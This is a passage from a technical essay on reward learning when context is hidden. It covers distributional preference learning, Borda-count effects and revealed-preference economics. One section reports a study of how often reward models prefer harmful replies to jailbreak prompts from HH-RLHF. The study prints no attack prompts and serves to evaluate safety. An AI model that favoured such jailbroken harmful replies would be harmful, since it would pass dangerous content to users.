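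Their preferences also varied more than the kitchen example suggests. Before answering any queries, the participants wrote down how they wanted context to affect each distance. Seven of the 12 said the hand should stay further from a hotter stove, and the other five each described something different. One wanted the robot to stay at least half the countertop's width away whenever the stove was on at all. Another drew a circle around the stove and didn't mention heat. In the trained models, one person's robot could go anywhere when the stove was off, while another's still avoided the space directly above it. A fact about the kitchen can therefore be reward-relevant for one owner but not another, and a robot that learned the effect of heat from the first would serve the second badly.

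The study doesn't show whether people would have picked heat as the context that matters, because the researchers told them to describe its effect. One participant went beyond the question, wanting the hand further away as the stove got hotter "except when there's a spatula in hand". The robot's description of the scene included how sharp the utensil was, so its model had some chance of learning the exception. Without the utensil in the description, this person's answers would have looked inconsistent, and collecting more of them wouldn't have helped.

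## Fourth answer: estimate the effect of context that was never recorded

A reward model can't take unrecorded context as input, so the fourth answer is to have it predict a probability distribution over rewards for each option instead of a single number. The missing context might be who the annotator was, how she understood the question or what she could see at the time. For example, a robot that can't see the spatula could still learn that this person's answers vary when the stove is hot, and roughly by how much.

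Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) argued for this approach in *Distributional Preference Learning* by working out what ordinary reward learning does when context is hidden.

### The college grant

In their example, a company trains an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college, and asks its customers which content they find helpful. Some questions are about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer to read about something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. This helps most students slightly but seriously harms those who needed the grant. Family income affected the customers' answers, but it isn't one of the reward model's inputs.

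Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Call the other content A and the grant information B. For 80% of students A is better by 1, and for the remaining 20% B is better by 10. The average difference is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so B is the better option on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, well-off students choose A 73% of the time and low-income students almost never do, so A wins

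0.8 × 0.7311 + 0.2 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.5849,

or about 58% of comparisons. The learned reward therefore favours A, by 0.34. (Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each student always picks what is better for her. In that case A wins 80% of the time and leads by 1.39.)

The low-income students' stronger preference has almost no effect because a comparison records which option won but not by how much. If the grant were worth 1,000 to them instead of 10, A would still win 58% of the time.

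### Ordinary reward learning as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks options by their *Borda count*. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, the name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who introduced or reintroduced this voting rule in the 18th century. With N options, the Borda count of option a is

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ P(a chosen over b),

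where the sum runs over every option b, and a counts as winning half the time against itself.

The proof starts from the point where the training error is lowest. There, every option a satisfies

Σ [P(a over c) in the model − P(a over c) in the data] = 0,

where the sum runs over all the other options c. The model may get individual contests wrong, but it must give each option the right total number of wins. Raising an option's reward raises its total in the model, so options that win more in the data end up with higher rewards.

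The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward function that can take any value, and annotators who see every pair equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* defines the count more generally, as an average over whichever replies the annotators compare. The ranking can therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collects.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. X is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest. Y is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and it is always worth 3 when X is worth 10. Z is always worth 2.

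| Option | Average reward | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Y | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

X has the highest average reward and beats both Y and Z, but the learned reward ranks Y first because Y beats Z so often. If the developer dropped Z from the data, X would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same weakness in reward learning, where the Borda count can rank another option above one that wins every head-to-head contest.

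Borda voting also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose five annotators rank replies A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins eight pairwise comparisons and B wins seven. If the two who prefer B pretend to rank A last, A's total falls to six and B comes first.

The Borda count in effect replaces an option's reward in each context with its percentile rank among all the options there, then averages the ranks, so it gives little weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this a fault in the grant example but not in every case, because serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

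The Borda count is sometimes harmless. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently, the learned reward generally ranks the options by their average reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the theorem to show that a single reward learned from the whole crowd also ranks two options correctly if one is better than the other in every hidden context.

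In general, though, no way of processing the comparisons can recover the average reward. Suppose option A is always worth 0, and B is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, so B is better by 1 on average. Now suppose B is instead equally likely to be worth 1 or −3, so it is worse by 1 on average. If people always pick what is better for them, each option wins half the comparisons in both cases. A method that uses only the comparisons must give the same ranking in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

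### Learning a range of rewards

Distributional preference learning changes what the reward model reports about each option. In the mean-and-variance version, the model gives option A an average reward μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A, and treats its reward as a draw from a bell curve. The probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the categorical version, the model spreads each option's probability over ten evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1. It predicts how often A wins by adding up the probability of every pair of values in which A's is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Both versions draw the rewards of A and B independently, although in life the same hidden context may affect both.

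Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 has a reward equal to its number. Each option from 0.8 upwards has an equal chance of a reward of twice its number or zero, so its average reward is still its number. Option 0.9 should therefore rank above option 0.79, but it wins only half of its comparisons while 0.79 wins about 89%, so ordinary learning ranks 0.79 higher. The distributional models correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of possible rewards.

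A model that accounts for the spread can still get the ranking wrong. In the grant example, A's true value minus B's has an average of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. If the difference followed a bell curve, A would win 39% of comparisons, but A wins 58%. The mean-and-variance model can fit 58% only by giving A the higher average, which repeats the original mistake. The categorical model can represent B as usually a little worse and occasionally much better, but comparisons of A with B don't determine how much better.

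The mean-and-variance model has another ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model's predictions stay the same if every average and every standard deviation doubles, or if every average rises by the same amount. The paper fixes the scale with two extra labels for each reply, one recording whether it passes a low quality threshold and the other whether it passes a high one.

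Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If a reply has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 16% chance of passing the second, its average reward is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four datasets in which annotators disagree. The labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so they may not reflect how much people differ.

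### Helpful, harmless or both

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried distributional learning on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators compared some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison isn't given the criterion the annotator used, so the criterion is a hidden context.

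At first the models could predict from the prompt which standard the annotators had used, because harmful prompts mostly came with harmlessness labels. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

The test used 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, with one safe reply and one harmful reply in each pair. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful reply, and how often it agreed with human annotators about which of two replies to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. A cautious model scores each reply by the 1st percentile of that reply's rewards, the value that 99% of them exceed.

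| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

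When they scored replies by average reward, both distributional versions preferred the harmful reply slightly more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from scoring replies more cautiously, by a low percentile of their reward. Suppose a safe reply has an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harmful one has an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The harmful reply scores higher on average but lower at the 1st percentile, at −0.83 compared with −0.16 for the safe one.

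The cautious categorical model scored the harmful reply higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model, and its agreement on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. That is a useful gain, but the researchers scored existing replies and didn't train a chatbot with these rewards. They also put the hidden context into the data themselves.

The models can also estimate how much hidden context matters across a whole dataset. The measure is

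r² = (variance of the average rewards) / (variance of the average rewards + average variance within each option).

An r² of 1 means that the options explain all the variation, and a lower r² means that hidden context explains more of it. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, since r² was lowest on the mixture in each. But the mean-and-variance model's r² on the mixture was the same as the categorical model's on the harmlessness data alone, so an engineer can only compare values from the same version.

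### Detecting an unsettled preference without settling it

Pitis and colleagues object that a distributional model does not resolve an indeterminate preference. In their example of two essays about pineapple on pizza, a perfect distributional model would learn that both essays have a wide spread of rewards, but this would not determine which one to give a student writing for a nutrition class. They prefer to state or infer the context. This also lets the developer decide how to combine contexts, for instance by averaging rewards or by choosing a jury of people whose views should count, instead of getting a Borda count by default.

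Hadfield-Menell (2023), one of the method's inventors, had already described a more modest role for it in the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, saying that its main use was probably to detect hidden context. High variance should prompt developers to look at their data more carefully, and perhaps to represent more of the context. Developers who use the method this way can find where they need the third answer.

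Another reply is that a system can act sensibly on a spread even when it can't identify its cause. The cautious reward models avoided harmful replies even though they had no data showing that the annotators had answered two different questions. This works well when the cautious option has little downside, as is usually the case when a chatbot declines a harmful request.

Caution works less well for the grant. Suppose the other content is worth 0 to everyone, and the grant information is worth −1 to most students and +10 to the rest. The grant information's 1st percentile is −1, so a cautious assistant leaves it out. Now suppose the grant information is worth 0 to everyone, and the other content is worth +1 to most students and −10 to the rest. A cautious assistant then shows the grant. Both descriptions fit every comparison between the two options. Caution protects the low-income students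 only if the model counts missing the grant as a loss.

### Using the context that is recorded

Even when some context was never recorded, the data usually includes other context that helps. *MiCRo* (2025) models annotators as several groups, each with its own reward, and uses the prompt to estimate how much weight each group should get. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) instead uses recorded facts about the user, so a chatbot explaining stars to small children doesn't have to rely on college students' ratings.

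*Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) predicts a whole distribution of preferences from the recorded context. Its example is a ride-sharing company whose drivers don't always follow the recommended route, because they have their own tastes and know the roads. The company records features of each stretch of road and the share of drivers who use it. For each stretch, a neural network uses the features to predict a distribution of how undesirable drivers find it. The program draws values from these distributions, finds the route with the lowest total for each draw, and compares the resulting traffic with the real traffic. Training adjusts the network until the two match.

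The company can then assign drivers to riders cautiously, by minimising the average cost in the worst 5% of cases. On simulated road grids, Hudson and colleagues measured surprise as the squared gap between the cost the company expected and the true expected cost. Their method reduced surprise by a factor of 2.4 to 114 compared with a planner that knew the drivers' true average preferences but ignored the spread, and by 1.6 to 25 compared with other cautious methods. Because the gap is squared, a factor of 114 means the gap itself shrank about elevenfold. The other methods rarely led to costs higher than expected, so most of their errors were overestimates of cost.

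The company also has an easier task than most users of reward models because it only needs to predict which way drivers will go. It doesn't need to judge whether their choices are right, so it can include both habits and considered preferences in the same distribution.

### A few choices from a new person

When the hidden context is the person's identity, a few of her choices may reveal enough of it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses a transformer to predict a new person's next choice from several of her earlier ones. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without retraining.

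They first prove that a simplified, one-layer transformer makes wrong predictions for some new people, even with unlimited examples. The transformer codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference between the two options' features, and averages the products. It then applies a fixed linear formula, learned from earlier people, to that average. Someone who picks the salad 99% of the time can't pick it much more often, so the average barely changes as a strong preference gets stronger, and no linear formula can correct for this in everyone.

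Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to new people from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof shows only that the simplified transformer's formula prevents it. The choices themselves can contain enough information, because the proof assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, and under that model an ordinary fit to enough varied comparisons from one person would recover her reward.

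Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They assume that a person gathers evidence at a rate equal to the reward difference, with random fluctuations, until she has enough to decide. Strong preferences then produce quick choices, and

reward difference = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time).

In the grant example, this model predicts that low-income students would answer more than four times as fast as well-off students, so response times could provide the missing information about the strength of their preferences. But careful people take longer over every choice, and the formula combines a person's carefulness with the scale of her reward, so a slow answer could mean either that a student's preference is weak or that she is careful.

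The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated people and on 42 real ones. The real participants chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. The model was given 16 of each person's earlier choices. In the simulation, "new" people had a different kind of reward from those in the training data. In the food test, they were held-out participants.

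| People | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, new | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, familiar | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices, new | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times clearly helped with new people, even outside the simplified model. But the food test was easier than it sounds, because the model also received each person's ratings of the foods and had to learn only how that person weighed one pair against another.

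*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that needs no response times. It treats each person's reward as a weighted mixture of a few basic rewards, so it only has to estimate the weights from a new person's choices. This takes very few comparisons, but it works only if the basic rewards already cover what that person cares about.

### How much could be missing

When nobody can recover the hidden context, an analyst can still estimate how much of it would be needed to explain people's choices. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would conclude that B is better and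 that a quarter of the decisions were wrong, even though all of them may have been right.

The method first fits one shared reward to the recorded data and then freezes it. For each episode, such as one patient's stay in hospital, it adds the smallest adjustment to the reward that makes the doctor's actions look nearly optimal. The adjustment's size is the sum of its absolute values. The adjustment applies around certain recorded situations, so it also shows where information seems to be missing. If the doctors were acting well, a large adjustment means that the records lack a lot of relevant information.

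Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated journeys where they knew what was missing. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one determined two turns, and 2.7 when two independent hidden facts determined two turns. They then hid features of a cancer simulator and of real intensive-care records. The percentages are the share of treatment decisions that the model matched.

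| Data | What the model could see | Shared reward only | With adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
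| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew as the researchers hid more useful information, and hardly changed when the hidden features predicted little. This is good evidence that the size of the adjustments measures something real. The higher accuracy is weaker evidence, because the method fits each adjustment to the same actions it then explains.

None of this shows that the doctors were right. Even with every recorded feature available, the intensive-care data needed an average adjustment of 5.63. The doctors may have noticed things at the bedside that nobody wrote down, or they may have treated similar patients differently for no good reason. Benac and colleagues say they assume the first. Someone who trusted the records more than the doctors would interpret the adjustment as a measure of the doctors' error.

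### Diversity or error

The same ambiguity arises in reward models for chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational choices as a form of hidden context, so a wide spread in the scores their models predict can come from people wanting different things or from one person making mistakes.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) assumes the problem is wrong labels, and estimates that their share of public preference datasets ranges from small to nearly 50%. If half the labels were wrong at random, the labels would contain no information. But they would also split evenly if two equally large groups had firm and opposite preferences, and in that case every label would be correct.

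*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that all annotators share one reward and differ only in how rationally they choose. An engineer can check this assumption if the data record who gave each answer. A low β can't reverse a preference, so it can't explain why the low-income students would reliably choose the grant information.

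A more direct approach is to look for contradictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a record as an error if the annotator preferred one reply but gave the other a higher grade. If two annotators prefer the same reply and disagree only about whether the other is normal or bad, the model keeps both opinions. This filter is safe but catches few biased answers, since most are consistent with the annotator's grades. For example, someone who gets the Linda problem wrong can still give the answer she chose the higher grade.

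Ghafouri and colleagues describe ratings with no preference behind them and ratings based on weak preferences that an annotator forms while answering. Asking the same people again would help identify both, because people should repeat answers that reflect firm preferences and will often change answers they improvised. But repetition can't distinguish what people want from their mistakes. People can repeat a mistake for years, and the woman who orders salad in the morning and a burger at noon may have good reasons for both.

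The distinction affects what a system should do. If annotators fall into two groups with firm preferences, a chatbot can ask the user which reply suits her purpose. If they answered at random because they didn't care, asking would waste her time. The reward model's output may have the same spread in both cases.

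## Fifth answer: count only the choices that hold in every context

Under the fifth answer, which comes from economics, a system ranks one option above another only if the person chooses it over the other in every situation, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. The system would then conclude that the woman's lunch orders don't show whether salad or a burger is better for her, though they may show that either is better than no lunch.

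Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed the main version of this answer in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Economists have long used people's choices to judge whether a policy makes them better off. Bernheim and Rangel wanted to keep doing this when choices conflict, without needing a theory of what the person really wants.

### The option and the conditions of choosing

They divide a choice situation into the options on offer and an *ancillary condition*, a feature that may affect what someone picks but that the analyst ignores when judging how well off that person is. Examples are the time of the choice, the layout of the options, the default and a number the person has just heard. Calling the hour of the woman's order ancillary means treating the salad as the same option at both hours. It doesn't imply that either order was a mistake.

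Bernheim and Rangel admit that almost any feature could count as part of the option instead, which would bring back Broome's emptiness problem. Broome asked which differences can justify a preference, but they suggest imagining that somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. Features of her experience, such as the colour of a car, stay the same whoever chooses, while features of the act of choosing change with the chooser. The description of an option should include only features of her experience.

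This test separates two kinds of hunger in the lunch example. If the woman eats at noon either way, she is equally hungry when she eats, and the two situations differ only in how hungry she is when she orders. So her hunger while ordering is ancillary, while her hunger while eating is part of the option. The test works less well for Armstrong's rude chocolate seller. A robot that buys the chocolates spares the buyer the seller's rudeness, but the seller still gets her money, and she may mind that. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line between what is ancillary and what is part of the option in different places. They argue that their method works wherever the line is, and that it helps show when analysts disagree about welfare because they drew the line differently.

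### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel call their ranking rule the unambiguous choice relation and write it as P*:

x P* y if the person never picks y when x is available, under any ancillary condition that counts.

Suppose the phone buyer picks plan 2 when the page shows only plans 1 and 2, picks plan 1 when it also shows plan 3, and never picks plan 3 when she could have another plan. The relation then ranks plans 1 and 2 above plan 3 but doesn't rank those two against each other. Their bills differ by $1.20 a month, so she can lose at most that much if a system picks the wrong one.

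P* can't run in a circle if the data include choices from every set of options. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, and the person had to choose from all three. She couldn't pick y, because she never picks y when x is available, and for similar reasons she couldn't pick z or x. That would leave her nothing to pick, so the circle is impossible. But P* can run in a circle if it is built only from pairwise comparisons, such as those often used to train language models.

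In any choice that counts, P* also never ranks another available option above the one the person picked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other relation with this property ranks only some of the pairs that P* ranks.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, use a similar set-up. They pair a set of options A with a frame f, and an *extended choice function* gives the person's choice for each pair. A frame is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their definition therefore includes a judgement about relevance that Bernheim and Rangel leave to the analyst. Salant and Rubinstein identify conditions under which a single ranking describes everything a person would choose under at least one frame. Even when such a ranking exists, they think it is worth studying how the frame affects the choice.

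Bernheim and Rangel also compare P* with a relation that Rubinstein and Salant proposed separately, which uses only choices between two options. Suppose a shopper takes strawberry jam when the only alternative is buying nothing, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavours. The pairwise relation ranks the jam above buying nothing. P* leaves them unranked, because he once bought nothing when he could have had the jam. Bernheim and Rangel think either judgement is defensible given his choices.

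### Eighty per cent and twenty per cent

Applied strictly, P* doesn't rank salad against a burger for the woman, because she sometimes picks each of them. Dropping the noon orders doesn't help, since one in five of her morning orders is still a burger. Under Boltzmann choice, every option has some chance of being picked, so with enough data a reward model that used the strict rule would not rank any pair of options.

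A softer version follows from one of Bernheim and Rangel's theorems. Suppose that under each ancillary condition a person's choices maximise some utility function, and that every set of options can occur under every condition. P* then ranks x above y exactly when x has the higher utility under all of them. An engineer can put fitted rewards in place of the utilities and rank A above B only if

r(A, d) > r(B, d) for every condition d that counts.

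Like the first answer, this one treats variation within each situation as noise, but it doesn't average across situations. The salad leads by 1.39 in the morning and trails by 1.39 at noon, so the two lunches remain unranked. If the engineer throws out the noon orders as suspect, the salad ranks first, and if she throws out the morning orders, the burger does.

### Grounds for throwing out a choice

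Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. He may have overlooked one, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly predicted the consequences of his choice. In one of their examples, someone chooses x when he hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we have good reason to follow the choice of x. Evidence that he is blind, or a brain scan showing damage to his visual system, would support the same conclusion.

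The time of a choice is harder to judge. Some people would trust the woman's morning orders because she isn't tempted when she makes them, while others would trust her noon orders because she can feel how hungry she is. Bernheim and Rangel say choices can't settle this, and would count both orders unless other evidence shows a misunderstanding.

They also consider following whatever a person usually does. If the woman placed 90% of her orders in the morning, this rule would favour salad. But frequency is hard to define, because an analyst can split one situation into many slightly different ones and count each separately. People may also decide best in a rare situation, for example if it is the only one that presents the information clearly.

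Bernheim revised some of these views in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). He and Rangel had argued that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper, but he now argues that they deserve it because they express people's judgements about their own lives. He also calls "true preferences" fictions. In his view, people weigh the parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights may vary with the situation, so two choices can conflict without either being a mistake.

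This makes it harder to prove that a choice was a mistake. Bernheim requires evidence that the person misunderstood her options, given the information she had, and that she would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, and takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her choice was a mistake if she would take the red box after looking inside both, but not if she prefers pears to apples and would still take the yellow one.

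Bernheim applies this standard to a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, who found that people buy less when price tags include sales tax. They treated purchases made when the tag left out the tax as mistaken. But their survey found that shoppers knew about the tax, and Bernheim says the tag may have drawn attention to a different consideration. Errors about compound interest are easier to establish. Ten dollars growing at 6% a day for 15 days comes to about $24. If someone would pay less for that investment than for a promise of $24 in 15 days, and also fails a test on compound interest, there is good reason to give less weight to the lower price.

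The Linda problem could meet Bernheim's standard, because an experimenter can check whether people understand the relevant law of probability and whether they change their answer once they understand it. The lunch orders, as described, don't meet it, because nothing suggests that the woman misunderstands either meal at either hour.

### What consistent choosers prefer

To apply the rule to one person, an analyst has to know what that person would choose in each situation, but most datasets record each person's choice in only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate the preferences of consistent choosers, people who would pick the same option under either of two frames, without knowing who they are.

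Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Those who opt in go against the default, so Goldin and Reck infer that they would share their data under either policy. Similarly, the 35% who opt out would refuse under either policy. The remaining 25% follow the default. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 40/75 of them, or 53%, prefer to share. In general, if a share a picks an option when the frame pushes against it, and a share b picks it when the frame pushes towards it, then

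share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = a / (a + 1 − b).

The formula requires four assumptions:

1. The frame doesn't change what people want.
2. The frame a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose under either frame, as when chance decides which one she gets.
3. People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

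Goldin and Reck use records from a large American health care and insurance firm that Madrian and Shea had studied in 2001. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the firm's pension plan, and 49.1% did. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically unless they opted out, and 85.9% were in the plan. The formula gives

0.491 / (0.491 + 0.141) = 0.777.

So 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan.

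The first assumption is plausible here, since how much someone wants to save shouldn't depend on which form she has to fill in. The second is reasonable too, because the employees hired before and after the change had similar observable characteristics. The third is more doubtful. If short-sightedness keeps someone out of the plan under both policies, the formula counts her as not wanting a pension, because it can correct only for mistakes that the change of frame reveals.

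The fourth assumption fails if some employees do the opposite of the default. If 5% did, they would sign up under the old policy and opt out under the new one, so the formula would count them once among those who always enroll and once among those who never do. Removing them from both groups gives 0.441 / (0.441 + 0.091), or 83%. Including them pulls the estimate towards one half, so without the fourth assumption 77.7% is a lower bound.

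None of this shows what the other 36.8% prefer, and they may differ from the consistent employees. Someone with a lot to gain from a pension will fill in the form to get one, while someone who barely cares will accept the default. Education could also affect both how much people want to save and how easily a default sways them. In the pension data, groups where more employees were consistent also had a larger share of consistent employees who preferred to enrol. The table shows how the estimates change with the assumptions about the other 36.8%.

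| Assumptions | Inconsistent employees who prefer the plan | All employees who prefer the plan |
|---|---|---|
| First three only | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| All four, and consistent employees are at least as keen as the rest | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| All four, and employees of the same pay, age, sex and race are alike | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| All four, and within such groups only the stakes decide who resists the default | 56.1% | 69.2% |

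The four assumptions alone imply that at least about half of all employees prefer the plan. The more precise figures in the last two rows depend on a theory of why people follow defaults.

Another way to learn about inconsistent people is to make some of them consistent, for instance by giving them more time to decide. In Goldin and Reck's hypothetical extension of the privacy example, such a change raises the share of consistent customers from 75% to 95%, but the share who would allow their data to be used under both policies rises only from 40% to 45%. So 25% of the newly consistent customers (5 of 20 percentage points) prefer to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start (40 of 75).

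The formula could also apply to the menus that list either the salad or the burger first. Suppose the 80% and 20% came from different diners who each received one of the menus at random. Then 40% of diners would choose consistently, and half of that group would prefer the salad. Among all diners, the share who prefer the salad could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, or from 0% to 100% if some diners avoid the first item.

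### Whether there is a preference underneath

In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When it was described as resulting in 400 deaths, 22% did. If participants were randomly assigned to the two descriptions, Goldin and Reck's formula implies that half of them were consistent and that 44% of those preferred the safe programme. The other half chose according to the wording, and it isn't obvious that they had any preference of their own.

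Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that no context-free preference underlies such choices. If they are right, removing the effect of the wording doesn't reveal what those people wanted all along. This is most directly a problem for the second answer, which assumes that biases distort a stable reward.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, state the problem as a conflict between two principles. Under *consumer sovereignty*, whatever a person would choose in a given context is better for her in that context. Under *normative context-independence*, what is better for her is the same in every context. Both principles can hold if her choices never vary, but an analyst has to give one up if her choices do vary. For the lunch orders, consumer sovereignty means that salad is better in the morning and a burger is better at noon. Context-independence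 means that one lunch is better at both hours, but it doesn't identify which.

A weaker principle, *normative individualism*, can still hold despite the conflict. Under this principle, x can be better than y only if the person would choose x in some context, and x must be better if she would choose it in every context. Like P*, it does not settle the ranking when her choices conflict.

In reply, Bernheim accepts that true preferences don't exist and argues that his method doesn't need them. When Norma chooses for herself, she weighs her experience to select something good for her. An adviser selecting on her behalf has the same purpose, so Norma's choices are the right guide even if she formed her judgement on the spot. If she forms different judgements in different situations, the adviser has to accept the conflict.

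Goldin and Reck also reply that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preferences can stop at the 77.7%. This defends their formula but not their estimates for all employees, which assume that everyone has a preference that the default doesn't change. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for attempts to fill in the missing rankings than for the fifth answer itself. But the fifth answer still assumes that agreement across the observed situations means something, and people could always choose differently in an untried one.

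### Acting without a complete ranking

A cautious reward model built on P* could output a range for each pair of options, from the smallest to the largest reward difference across the contexts that count. If the whole range is above zero, the first option ranks higher. If the range includes zero, as it does for salad and burger (−1.39 to +1.39), the model does not rank the pair.

The range can still guide some decisions. Bernheim gives the example of a man who would sell his football tickets for between $50 and $60, depending on how someone frames the question. Using the tickets is worth at least $50 and at most $60 to him, so he should accept an offer of $70 and refuse one of $40, but his choices don't settle whether he should accept $55.

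The same reasoning works for lunch. Suppose the burger comes with a dessert that adds 2 to the woman's reward at either hour. The burger with dessert then leads the salad by 0.61 in the morning and 3.39 at noon, so the system should order it. If the dessert adds only 1, the burger with dessert trails by 0.39 in the morning and leads by 2.39 at noon, so the two meals remain unranked. These calculations assume that her rationality parameter is the same at both hours, because otherwise the two reward differences would be on different scales.

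Doing nothing isn't always the cautious choice. If the woman prefers either lunch to none at both hours, P* ranks "order nothing" below both meals, so a system that refused to order would pick the one option her choices clearly rule out. It could order either meal without going against P*, or it could ask her. But she may say salad if asked in the morning and burger if asked at noon. Bernheim and Rangel raise the same objection to asking people which of their choices to follow, because the answer is another choice made under some ancillary condition.

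The rule also becomes less useful with more contexts, because each new context can remove rankings but can't add any between options the person has already compared. If each of 20 contexts independently had a 5% chance of reversing a preference, only 36% of the rankings would hold in all 20. When too few rankings remain, Bernheim advises looking for evidence that some choices rest on a misunderstanding. For the lunch orders, the system could record how satisfied the woman is after each meal and check whether she predicts her satisfaction better in the morning or at noon.

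## Whether choices alone can show which features matter

Asking the woman how satisfied she is after each meal provides evidence beyond her choices, but engineers would often prefer to do without it because choices are easy to record and satisfaction is hard to measure. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a system couldn't work out from her choices alone whether hunger changes what she wants, even if it watched her order lunch for years in hundreds of different situations. Someone would also have to give it assumptions about how her wants lead to her choices.

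### Any reward fits any behaviour

They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns. One is a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The other is a chooser model p, which they call a planner. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, meaning a complete list of what the person does in each situation. All her skill and all her biases belong to p. If π is her actual policy, the pair (p, R) is *compatible* with it when

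p(R) = π.

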